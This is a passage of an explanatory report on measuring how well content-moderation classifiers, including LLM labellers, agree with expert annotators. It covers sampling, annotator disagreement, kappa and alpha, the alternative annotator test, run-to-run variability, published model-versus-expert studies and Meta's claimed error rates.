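Pinterest's system samples individual posts. Dobi and colleagues set each post's chance of selection in proportion to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives low-scoring posts a chance of selection, and posts without a score receive a typical one. Each sampled post then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. For three policies, using the risk score produced 6 to 11 times as many violations per sample as using views alone. However, relying too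 heavily on the score makes estimates less precise. In a simulation, raising it to the fourth power made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few posts then carried very large weights.

Weighting can't make up for having almost no posts from one political side. If the classifier gives higher scores to one side's posts, a sample based on those scores will contain few from the other side. A platform can avoid this by setting a minimum number of posts for each side of each issue and selecting posts in the same way on both. The sample should include the heated but permitted posts that best test whether a classifier follows the policy. It needs enough posts from each side to compare them, but the two sides don't have to break the rules equally often.

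Languages need separate samples too, as do countries that share a language. Tonneau and colleagues drew equal samples for eight languages and four English-speaking countries, with three annotators for each. Political groups were the target of up to 66 percent of the hate in the German sample, while 41 percent of the hate in the Indian sample was religious, mostly against Muslims. An American test set, even if translated, would therefore have the wrong mix of posts for German or for India.

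### Labelling and adjudicating

At least two annotators, and preferably three or more, should label each post without seeing each other's answers or the classifier's. They should see the same context the classifier receives, such as the author's profile or the post it replies to. Suvarna and colleagues found that adding a conversation around a post could change its label in either direction.

Even careful annotators disagree. The two students at Sciences Po agreed on 72.6 percent of labels overall but only 50.6 percent for hate speech. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate three causes of disagreement: mistakes in carrying out the task, an unclear policy and a difference of values. They looked for these causes in a dataset where 123 people had judged the safety of chatbot replies in 350 conversations. For each annotator,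 they fitted simple rules that predicted the person's labels from the content of the conversation, then compared those rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels.

**Carelessness**, or a misunderstanding of the task, usually shows up as a pattern in one person's labels. For example, some annotators marked conversations unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Asking annotators to review their own work can also reveal mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their labels and later judged whether the explanations were valid. A label that its own annotator no longer defends is probably a mistake. The remedy is to retrain the annotator and correct the labels.

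**An unclear rule** leads careful annotators to disagree about a particular kind of post, and each side can defend its answer from the rule's wording. Oesterling and colleagues found that some annotators marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts had marked such replies safe, but the policy did not settle the question. The Sciences Po annotators had similar trouble with posts that used derogatory words without attacking a particular group, because it was unclear whether an insult needs a target. When a rule is unclear, the platform should amend the codebook and relabel every post of that kind, including those the annotators happened to agree on.

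**A difference of values** remains when annotators understand the rule the same way but still disagree after discussing it. Such disagreements often follow political, religious or group lines. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) used discussion among annotators to uncover how each interpreted the labels, which can help distinguish a difference of values from a misunderstanding. The statistical model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates the difficulty of a post from an annotator's bias and momentary lapses, and tests whether one shared truth fits the labels better than individual truths.

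Annotators may disagree because a rule is unclear or because their values differ, and it is often hard to separate the two causes. One post in the Sciences Po sample argued that feminism harms women by forcing them into roles for which they are biologically unsuited. Annotators labelled it anything from normal to hate speech. If the platform added a sentence to its rules permitting arguments about gender roles, the annotators might all label the post as permitted. But that sentence would settle a moral question in favour of one side, and some annotators would still think the post hateful.

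An adjudicator should correct careless labels and help fix unclear rules, because the experts who disagreed have a reason to accept the result. When experts disagree because their values differ, the adjudicator can only add another opinion, with more authority behind it. If that opinion replaces the others, a classifier whose outputs reflect the adjudicator's values will look more accurate than one whose outputs don't, and nobody will be able to see why.

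Dataset builders commonly ignore these distinctions. *Web(er) of Hate* counted 48 datasets that used a simple majority to settle disagreements, 27 that used extra annotators and eight that used meetings. Nine discarded the disputed posts, which makes a test easier by removing the hardest cases.

### Keeping disagreements about values

The simplest way to preserve a difference of values is to store the distribution of labels, such as "six of ten annotators said this breaks the rule". A platform can then treat a classifier's error as more serious on a post with unanimous labels than on one with evenly divided labels. But a distribution doesn't show who disagreed. In a six-to-four split, each side could include all kinds of people, or the split could be between members of the targeted group and everyone else.

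*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps that information by training a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new post. The platform chooses the make-up of a twelve-person jury, for example half women or one-third conservatives. The system draws many such juries from the annotators, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It can also show how each juror would probably have voted, and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

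On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that made the same prediction for everyone. A version given only the annotators' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from modeling annotators individually. When moderators from Discord and Reddit designed juries, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. Their juries changed 14 percent of the decisions, though some of that change may have come from using a different model.

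A platform must still make a single decision about whether each post stays online, and users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. Gordon and colleagues accept this, writing that "we have to make a choice" because no classifier can satisfy everybody. Their method makes the choice visible, but someone still has to pick the jury, and a platform could pick one that gives the answers it wants. The method also predicts how the jurors would vote, so the real people never see the post.

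For enforcement, a written policy with one final label per post is easier to explain and to challenge. The platform can still keep each annotator's labels and whatever the annotators agreed to disclose about their backgrounds and politics. If critics object to the mix of annotators, the platform can recompute the results with a different mix and see which decisions would change.

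## Measuring disagreement between a model and experts

Once a platform has expert labels, it can run the classifier on the same posts and count where the two differ. Suppose it has 1,000 posts, each with one final expert label, and the experts marked 100 of them as breaking the rule. The classifier flags 125 posts:

| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say violation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
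| Experts say no violation | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Accuracy, the share of posts on which the model and the experts agree, is (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5 percent. A model that approved every post would be 90 percent accurate. Precision is 80 / 125, or 64 percent, and recall is 80 / 100, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is 45 / 900, or 5 percent.

### Kappa and alpha

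Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each flagged as many posts as before but picked them at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts flag 10 percent of the posts and the model flags 12.5 percent. If each flagged posts at random at these rates, both would flag 1.25 percent of posts (0.10 × 0.125) and both would pass 78.75 percent (0.90 × 0.875). Chance agreement is therefore 80 percent. Observed agreement is 93.5 percent, so kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.675. The model that passes everything agrees with the experts on 90 percent of posts, the same as its chance agreement, so its kappa is 0.

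Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels differ. Here the pool has 2,000 labels, of which 225 are "violation", so the expected disagreement is 20 percent. The model and the experts differ on 6.5 percent of posts, so alpha is 1 − 0.065 / 0.20, which is also 0.675. The two measures give different values when one labeller flags far more posts than the other. For the model that passes everything, alpha is −0.05.

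Alpha works with any number of labellers, even if some of them skipped some posts. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses this property to treat the model as one more labeller and calculate alpha for the mixed group. Alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement, which matters if the classifier gives scores for ranking. Weighted kappa does the same for two labellers. For example, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two ratings, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

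### When violations are rare

Both measures depend on the base rate. Suppose the classifier keeps its recall of 80 percent and its false positive rate of 5 percent, and only the share of posts that break the rule changes:

| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 94% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 64% | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 14% | 0.22 | 0.21 |

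Accuracy rises as violations become rarer, while kappa and alpha fall sharply. A platform that oversamples risky posts therefore has to weight the posts before calculating kappa. Otherwise, kappa will overstate agreement across the platform as a whole.

Agreement between people looks poor for the same reason. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people label texts for 14 political-science tasks. In four of the tasks, fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though the labellers agreed more than 85 percent of the time. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts who rarely disagreed had a kappa of only 0.067. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly 0 on some tasks because one annotator gave every item the same label.

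These last two papers also report the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) and Gwet's AC1, which are less sensitive to a dominant label. They are poor substitutes for ordinary kappa in moderation, where a classifier's job is to find rare cases, because a model that passes everything can score nearly as high as the classifier. On the 1,000 posts, the classifier gets an AC1 of 0.92 and a PABAK of 0.87, while a model that passes everything gets 0.89 and 0.80. A low ordinary kappa often points to a real problem. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes three models that agreed often on one category because they nearly always answered "no", but did not agree on which answers deserved a "yes".

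*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha, so that readers can distinguish inconsistent judging from the effect of one label being much more common than the other. A platform can also publish the four counts in the two-by-two agreement table, so that anyone can calculate these measures.

### What a single figure leaves out

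Suppose a second classifier flags 71 of the same 1,000 posts and also has a kappa of 0.675. It wrongly flags 11 permitted posts, compared with 45 for the first classifier, but it misses 40 violations, compared with 20 for the first. A platform would choose the second classifier if it worried more about silencing people than about leaving threats online.

Kappa also doesn't show which kinds of posts the errors fall on. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models' labels with crowd workers' labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12 percent of those without "you" or a related form, and 51 percent of those with four or more such words. It called "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic, but not the same sentence with "They're". Rewriting comments in the third person lowered the flag rate, which is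 good evidence that the wording itself caused many of the errors.

Haiku's labels showed comments becoming more toxic with each level of reply, because replies deep in a thread address other people more often, whereas the crowd's labels showed a slight fall. When each model flagged as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with the crowd more than Google's Gemma 3 did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26), yet Gemma's labels showed the slight fall and Haiku's showed a rise. Yue also proves that labels with a kappa of 0.9 could still show a substantial trend in either direction. A platform that relied on a classifier like Haiku would penalise people for arguing with each other, and could not detect this from the classifier's overall agreement score.

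### The human ceiling

Whether a kappa of 0.675 is good depends on how well the experts agree with each other, because a platform can't reasonably require more agreement than that from a classifier. If two experts who apply the policy separately reach only 0.70, the classifier does nearly as well as another expert would, but if they reach 0.90, it falls well short.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) gives an example from another field. An LLM and an expert each classified chatbots' replies to users who had disagreed with the chatbot. On one question their kappa was only 0.52, but the kappa between two experts was little higher, at 0.54.

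Nakamura and colleagues made this comparison for 13 models, using 100 texts from each of their 14 studies. In the seven studies where people agreed more, the human labellers had an average alpha of 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the human average was 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also had trouble with the same texts as people. In the first group of studies, they matched one of the three human labellers 89 percent of the time when the other two agreed with each other, and 66 percent of the time when the other two disagreed. The labellers were the paper's authors, who deliberately did no training and did not discuss hard cases, so a trained moderation team would probably agree more often and set a higher standard for the models to meet.

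"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for the agreement between experts, because a very good model can agree with an expert more often than another expert does. Suppose three experts judge whether posts break a rule, and each is right about 90 percent of them, with independent mistakes. Any two experts would agree on 82 percent of posts, but a perfect model would agree with each expert on 90 percent and with the majority of the three on 97 percent. A fair test therefore compares the model's agreement with one expert to that expert's agreement with another. Pinterest faces the same problem when it uses LLM labels to estimate how common violations are. It checks those labels against the majority vote of three reviewers, and Dobi and colleagues note that this majority differs measurably from a single review.

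Using agreement among human labellers as the upper limit for a model can also hide the flaws of a badly written policy. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and exclusions, the human labellers' agreement (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models improved too. Before the rewrite, a model with an alpha of 0.27 would have been judged as good as a human.

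A model and a person can have similar overall scores but make different mistakes, so comparing them on each type of error is more useful than comparing the scores. Yue also measured how often a single crowd worker flagged comments that the other workers considered non-toxic. The rate rose from 6 percent for comments without "you" to 10 percent for comments with four or more uses of the word, a far smaller increase than Haiku's.

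### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with humans into a procedure that gives a yes or a no. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen posts, and the model labels them too.
2. Leave out one person, say expert A. For each post, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as A.
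3. The model gets a point for the post if its share is at least as high as A's. A gets a point if A's share is at least as high as the model's. When they tie, both get a point. Divide each total by the number of posts.
4. Subtract an allowance from A's score, because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the model's score is significantly higher than A's reduced score.
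5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. If the model beats at least half of the people, it passes.

Suppose three experts label 100 posts, and the model and expert A are each compared with the other two experts. The model and A tie on 80 posts, the model is closer on 8, and A is closer on 12. Ties count for both, so the model scores 0.88 and A scores 0.92. Subtracting the allowance of 0.2 lowers A's score to 0.72, which is well below the model's, and the difference is statistically significant. With an allowance of 0.1, A's score is 0.82, and the difference is not statistically significant.

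The size of the allowance can therefore determine whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets. Below 0.05, the models failed on every dataset except one, and above 0.3 they passed on almost all of them. The allowance reflects what the platform saves on labelling, but wrong decisions harm users. A platform that uses the test for moderation should justify its allowance and also report the result with no allowance.

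With the recommended allowances, at least one of six models from 2024 passed on nine of the ten datasets under some form of prompting. Results also varied within datasets. On one about emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the other nine questions. A platform would have to run the test separately for each policy.

When violations are rare, a model can pass the test without catching any of them. Suppose the three experts agree perfectly on 100 posts, of which 10 break the rule, and a model passes all 100. The model ties with each expert on 90 posts and loses on 10, so it scores 0.90 and each expert scores 1.00. With the allowance for experts, the model still significantly beats all three and passes the test. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose giving more weight to posts with the rarer label. If violations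 and permitted posts counted equally overall in this example, the gap between each expert's score and the model's would grow from 0.1 to 0.5, and the model would fail.

The result also depends on the quality of the annotators. Careless annotators are easier for a model to beat, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree. If a platform has only one expert, it can test whether the model matches that expert more often than non-experts do, but it could make the model look good by recruiting non-experts who label poorly.

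The test also favours the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest possible score if it always predicts the majority label. They point out that with hate speech, the one annotator who recognises an attack may belong to an under-represented group, and they suggest giving such annotators more weight.

Large moderation datasets rarely have the same few people labelling every post. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares authors with the original, removes that requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of posts and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares alpha before and after. By default, the model may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. For example, if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above about 0.56, and the result has to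 be statistically significant.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, on up to 20 datasets. The models passed in 35 percent of cases with the standard prompt and in 47 percent with the best prompt for each model. None passed on a hate-speech dataset with the standard prompt. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all annotators were pooled. When 13 demographic groups were tested separately, only one of the four passed for every group, and the other three failed for Latinx annotators. The new test also requires human agreement of at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement falls below 0.1.

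### Reading the disagreements

The first classifier and the experts disagreed about 65 of the 1,000 posts, few enough for someone to read them all. It helps to sort them first by direction, into the 45 the model wrongly flagged and the 20 it missed, and then by topic and by the person or group the post is about. The counts need to be converted to rates, because the sample may contain more posts on some topics than on others. For example, if 24 of the 45 false positives are about immigration and 21 are about other subjects, and the sample has 200 permitted posts about immigration and 700 about other subjects, the false positive rates are 12 percent and 3 percent, even though the counts are almost equal.

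Some of the 65 will be the experts' mistakes. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of texts on which models had been marked wrong. The original annotators were at fault in 10 of 35 cases for OpenAI's o3-mini and in 13 of 31 for GPT-4o. Reviewers who know which label came from the model may favour one side, so experts who did not label the posts the first time should see them in random order, without either label, and label them under the written policy. They should also be able to answer that the policy doesn't settle the matter.

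The blind set should include posts on which the model and the experts agreed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this when comparing two automated judges of chatbot output. People re-judged every item in a set of 990 that at least one judge had got wrong, plus a control sample that both had got right.

In the 1,000-post table, suppose the new experts side with the model on 18 of its 45 false positives and 2 of its 20 misses. The model was then right in 31 percent of the disagreements, and correcting those labels raises its measured accuracy from 93.5 to 95.5 percent. But re-judging only disagreements can never lower the measured accuracy, because it can't uncover mistakes that the model and the first experts share. If the new experts also re-judge 100 of the 935 agreed posts as a control and find two of them wrong, there are probably about 19 such mistakes among the 935, and the corrected accuracy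 falls to 93.6 percent.

A platform should report how often the model was right separately for each kind of disagreement. Majumdar and colleagues did so when they compared two models' labels on Bluesky posts. Human judges preferred Gemma 4's decision 89 percent of the time when the models differed over "sexual" and "porn", and 62 percent of the time when the models differed over "figurative" and "porn".

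Having experts re-judge disputed cases doesn't always settle them. For *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three psychologists reviewed 101 texts on which GPT-4 and the existing human labels differed. They split about evenly between the two, and agreed little with each other (pairwise kappas of 0.44, 0.16 and 0.11). *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) also found low agreement among expert adjudicators of medical text. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a larger group of experts decides the cases on which reasonable experts deeply disagree. This gives the platform a usable label, but a narrow vote is weak evidence that the model was wrong.

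### Sampling error and repeated runs

A different sample of 1,000 posts would have given somewhat different results. The 95 percent confidence interval for the classifier's recall runs from 71 to 87 percent, and for its precision from 55 to 72 percent. Kappa could plausibly lie between 0.60 and 0.75. Recall is uncertain because it depends on only 100 violations. If the sample had contained only 10 violations and the model had caught 8, the interval would run from 49 to 94 percent.

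The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate such intervals for any measure. It draws 1,000 posts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. If many posts come from the same conversation, it should draw whole conversations, since posts within a conversation are not independent. When comparing two classifiers, it should use the same posts for both in each round and calculate the difference in the measure.

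LLM classifiers add another kind of uncertainty, because the same model with the same prompt can label the same post differently. Setting the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero doesn't entirely remove this variation. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an LLM judge at temperature zero gave the same answers on 93 to 97 percent of items across repeated runs. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning had a larger effect, with a kappa of about 0.7 between the two versions. Replacing the label names with neutral codes, while keeping the same definitions, lowered kappa to between 0.55 and 0.57.

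That judge was assessing research questions in astronomy. On news comments, Yue found that Haiku changed 2.4 percent of its labels when it processed the same comments in a later batch, with a kappa of 0.93 between the runs. At that rate, 24 of the 1,000 posts would change labels, which is a large number compared with the 65 disagreements with the experts. The changes could largely cancel out in the averages and still matter to the 24 people who wrote the posts. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) repeated its hate-speech tests three times and found the models mostly consistent, but generally less so with definitions that contained exceptions, which are common in real policies.

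A model's verdicts vary much more between runs on hard cases than on average. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work at Reddit, had a model judge whether moderation decisions on the site were justified under its rules. They ran the model 1,000 times at a low temperature on each of 100 contested cases. In 44 of the cases, it judged the decision unjustifiable in 10 to 90 percent of the runs. They had picked half of the 100 cases because the model had already given inconsistent verdicts on them, so the figure for ordinary posts would be lower.

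A platform should run its classifier several times on the whole test set, with the settings it will use in practice, and report the range of scores and the share of posts whose label changed. But extra runs don't make up for a small sample, because running the model 100 times on 10 violations still gives information about only those 10.

### Conformity or correctness

All of these methods compare the model with people, so a critic can object that they measure conformity rather than correctness, since a model that shares the experts' prejudices will score well. Adding annotators won't help if they have the same blind spot, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that models and people share.

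O'Herlihy and Català provide some evidence for the objection. They examined more than 193,000 decisions that a model had made about Reddit posts, none of which Reddit enforced. The model did badly when measured against human moderators' decisions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 46 and 54 percent in two large samples, while for the 1,000-post table it would be 71 percent. But when a second model checked the decisions against the written rules, it rated 92 and 87 percent of them as supportable, including about 80 percent of the first model's apparent misses. In about 6 percent of cases, the model and the moderators agreed on a decision that the rules did not support.

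This measure probably makes the model look better than it was. A decision counted as defensible if an ambiguous rule could reasonably support it, even if the opposite decision was equally defensible. Leaving a post up is especially easy to defend, because it requires only that no rule clearly forbids the post. The checking model was also given the decision before judging it, so it may have produced reasons to support it. O'Herlihy and Català found a correlation of 0.66 between its judgements and those of 121 people, but they compared only 30 cases. Some of the moderators' "unsupported" removals may also have rested on unwritten community norms that everyone there understood.

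Measuring agreement with experts tests whether a classifier applies a policy as trained people would. The objection is right that it can't show that the policy is fair. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, explains that platforms generally write the rules for front-line reviewers to require as little personal judgement as possible. When such a rule clearly covers a post, there is a right answer, and if several experts independently reach the same one, that is good evidence that it is right. A model that disagrees with the experts because its own values are better is still not applying the rule, and users can't predict what it will do.

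When a policy leaves the decision on a post open, an expert label shows only which reading the platform prefers, and counting every departure from it as an error measures conformity to that preference. A platform can report agreement on such posts separately, and it can make them rarer by writing more detailed rules. O'Herlihy and Català used a model to check 37,286 decisions from the forum r/AskReddit against three versions of its rules. Given only the rules' titles, the model classified 18 percent of the decisions as ones that could reasonably have gone the other way. The share fell to 7 percent when the model had the full text, including exceptions and worked examples.

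## How closely models match experts, and correcting totals for their errors

Much of the public evidence on how well models match experts comes from political science, which has decades of hand-labelled texts. On some tasks, models agree with experts as closely as two panels of experts agree with each other, while on others agreement is not far above chance, depending largely on the kind of judgement required.

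### Tasks on which models do well

Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, used models to place political parties on six issues, such as immigration and economic policy. They started with 235 election manifestos in 21 languages. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a short English summary of each manifesto's position on each issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, or answered "not applicable" if a summary contained no position. The researchers ran the scoring once without examples and once with three, then averaged the scores for each party on each issue (up to 18).

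Benoit and colleagues compared these averages with surveys in which country specialists had placed the same parties. On most issues the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92. To find out how high it could reasonably be, they split the experts from one survey into two random halves, correlated the halves' averages, and repeated this 1,000 times. The correlation between halves was typically around 0.90, so the models came about as close to the experts as a second panel of experts would have. When the researchers repeated the work three months later, the new scores correlated above 0.95 with the old ones.

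The models' scores might have been based on each party's reputation in the training data instead of on the summaries. Benoit and colleagues argue that the results on decentralisation are evidence against this. Experts placed parties across the whole scale on that issue, but almost no manifesto opposed decentralisation, and the models' scores followed the manifestos. Scores based on reputation should have matched the experts' there too. A moderation classifier is similarly limited to the post and whatever context the platform supplies, while a human specialist may know what the author usually means.

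When a manifesto did not mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the party's general ideology, while Claude and Gemini more often reported no position. In moderation, the same difference could affect whether a model flags a veiled remark.

Placing parties is easier than moderating posts because averaging up to 18 scores cancels out many mistakes, whereas a platform may act on a single label. Correlation also ignores a constant shift, so it would have been just as high if the models had placed every party one point too far to the left. Benoit and colleagues therefore also compared the distributions of scores, and found a close match on four of the six issues, but not on decentralisation or the environment.

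Two earlier tests used GPT-4. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2025) tested how well it could identify a politician's party from a single Twitter message. GPT-4 was more accurate than experts, crowd workers and conventionally trained classifiers in all 11 countries, and was right 93.4 percent of the time in the United States. *Large language models as a substitute for human experts* (Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg, 2025) compared GPT-4 with expert coders on tweets and news articles from four countries. The labels covered whether a text was political, how negative it was, its sentiment and its ideology. GPT-4 was right up to 95 percent of the time, but did worse on long articles. Accuracy rose when an expert settled the cases on which repeated runs of the model disagreed.

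Törnberg's task had a right answer because a politician's party is a matter of public record, whereas questions such as "is this hateful?" often don't have one. Public test material may also have been in a model's training data. Pangakis and Wolken, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, consider this a likely flaw in much of the early research. To avoid it, they used password-protected datasets for their 27 tasks.

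### Tasks on which they do badly

In *Data annotation with large language models* (2025), Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu had 15 models relabel the texts behind 14 published political-science studies, then reran the original analyses. A reader's summary, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, puts agreement between the models and the original labels at a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.12 to 0.41. Pairs of models agreed somewhat better, at 0.16 to 0.69. The models' labels changed the conclusion in 37 percent of cases. According to *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, a second note by the same reader, this means that an estimated effect changed direction, or gained or lost statistical significance.

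These figures don't show that the models were wrong in all those cases. As Yang (2025) explains, some of the original labels came from older trained classifiers, which also make mistakes. The people who produced the others may have had training or instructions that were missing from the models' prompts. Alpha also falls when one label is rare.

Agreement was high when the text contained explicit evidence for the label and low when the labeller had to infer something. Newer results suggest that this is partly because people also disagree about labels that require inference. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that they did worse on the tasks on which people disagreed. Agreement among people, measured by alpha, was 0.87 for negative campaigning and 0.75 for taxes, but 0.22 for enforcement of smoking bans and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric.

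Such variation makes a fixed pass mark hard to justify. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) tested 46 models and classed them as reliable if alpha was at least 0.80 and unreliable if below 0.67. By that standard, the three people in Nakamura and colleagues' study would count as reliable on one of 14 tasks and unreliable on 11.

Nakamura and colleagues also asked subject specialists to label texts from two of the studies. Pairs of specialists agreed 93 percent of the time on texts where the models had mostly agreed, but only 60 percent of the time on texts where the models had been most divided. A platform could therefore find many of its hard posts by running several models and sending experts the posts on which the models differ. This would not reveal mistakes that all the models share.

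The distinction between explicit and inferred evidence has exceptions. Törnberg found that GPT-4 could often identify a party from unspoken references, which takes considerable inference. Models probably infer well when there is a fact to discover and their training contained many similar examples, but less well when the answer depends on where a particular codebook draws a line. Moderation policies include both explicit criteria, such as whether a post contains a listed slur, and criteria that depend on where the policy draws a line, such as whether a post "demeans" someone.

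Tests on moderation data are harder to interpret because the reference labels are often poor. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten human-labelled datasets and converted every label to "safe" or "unsafe". On macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.77, Llama Guard 0.74 and the researchers' own model, SafePhi, 0.89. But SafePhi was trained on nine-tenths of the pooled data, so it had learned those datasets' labelling conventions and the others had not. Some of those conventions are odd. Llama Guard was marked wrong for classifying as safe a text about eating yellow snow as a child and a report of tear gas fired at a crowd chanting for peace.

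### Meta's comparison with its own reviewers

Harrison Dupré quotes a statement that Meta gave the *Guardian* in November 2026 about its new moderation systems. Meta said that, on average, the systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10 percent more violations. These figures matter a great deal because Meta has handed so much of its reviewers' work to AI.

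Both figures are relative, and the statement does not include the human error rate they start from. Suppose Meta's reviewers remove 1,000 posts, and "mistakes" means posts they should have left up:

| | Correct removals | Mistaken removals | Share of removals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| AI compared with them | 990 | 87 | 8% |
| Careless reviewers | 600 | 400 | 40% |
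| AI compared with them | 660 | 348 | 35% |

Meta's claim would be true in both cases, but in the second more than a third of the AI's removals would be wrong.

Meta might also be using "mistakes" to mean the share of removals that are wrong instead of their number, or including posts that broke one rule but were removed under another. The statement also does not identify who judged which decisions were mistaken. If Meta's policy staff labelled the test posts, the figures measure agreement with the company's own reading of its rules. If Meta counted only decisions that users had successfully appealed, it would have missed every wrongful removal that nobody appealed.

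Outsourced reviewers working quickly through a queue are easier for an AI to beat than specialists with time to look up context. For a fair comparison, the people and the AI would have to judge the same randomly chosen posts with the same information.

An average can also hide groups of users for whom the AI is worse. Suppose 80 percent of the human reviewers' mistakes are on posts in English. If the AI makes 20 percent fewer mistakes than the reviewers in English and 15 percent more in other languages, the total still falls by 13 percent. Meta's figures could therefore be accurate even if its employees are right that the systems handle other languages badly. The employees also complained that wrongly penalised users now find it harder to get help, which a count of mistakes does not measure.

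The same statement dismissed as "baseless" the claims that Meta enforces its rules according to political affiliation. The two averages can't support that, because they aren't broken down by political side. Meta could make its comparison much more informative by publishing the error rates themselves for each policy and language, along with the number of posts, how it chose them and who supplied the reference labels.

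### How label errors distort totals

Platforms and researchers also use labels to measure how common something is, such as the share of posts that contain hate speech. A classifier's total is right only if it happens to make as many false positives as false negatives.

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small models, each with 7 billion parameters, on six tasks with four different prompts. The tasks used public sets of tweets that people had already labelled. With a neutral prompt, the models produced these totals on two of the tasks:

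| | Human labels | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets opposing abortion | 67.5% | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Tweets containing hate speech | 43.0% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |

All three models understated the share of tweets opposing abortion, Zephyr by 39.6 percentage points, and labelled too many tweets as taking no side. Anyone relying on their labels would have concluded that opponents were a minority, when they made up about two-thirds of the sample.

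Zephyr's total for hate speech was exactly right only because its errors happened to cancel out. Human labelers marked 215 of the 500 tweets as hateful. Zephyr missed 68 of those and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285. A correct total on one set of posts doesn't guarantee a correct total on another. If 1 percent of a platform's posts were hateful, the same error rates would produce an estimate of about 24 percent.

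No prompt fixed these problems for all the models. A prompt stressing safety and fairness made Zephyr understate opposition to abortion by 42.5 points. Mistral's estimate of that opposition ranged from 37.1 to 53.9 percent depending on the prompt. The abortion results come from only 280 tweets, and larger, newer models may do better.

Kotte recommends having people label 50 to 100 posts before using a model at scale, which is enough to detect an error of 40 percentage points. But even with 100 randomly chosen posts, the estimated share has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so a smaller error could go unnoticed.

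### Correcting a total with known error rates

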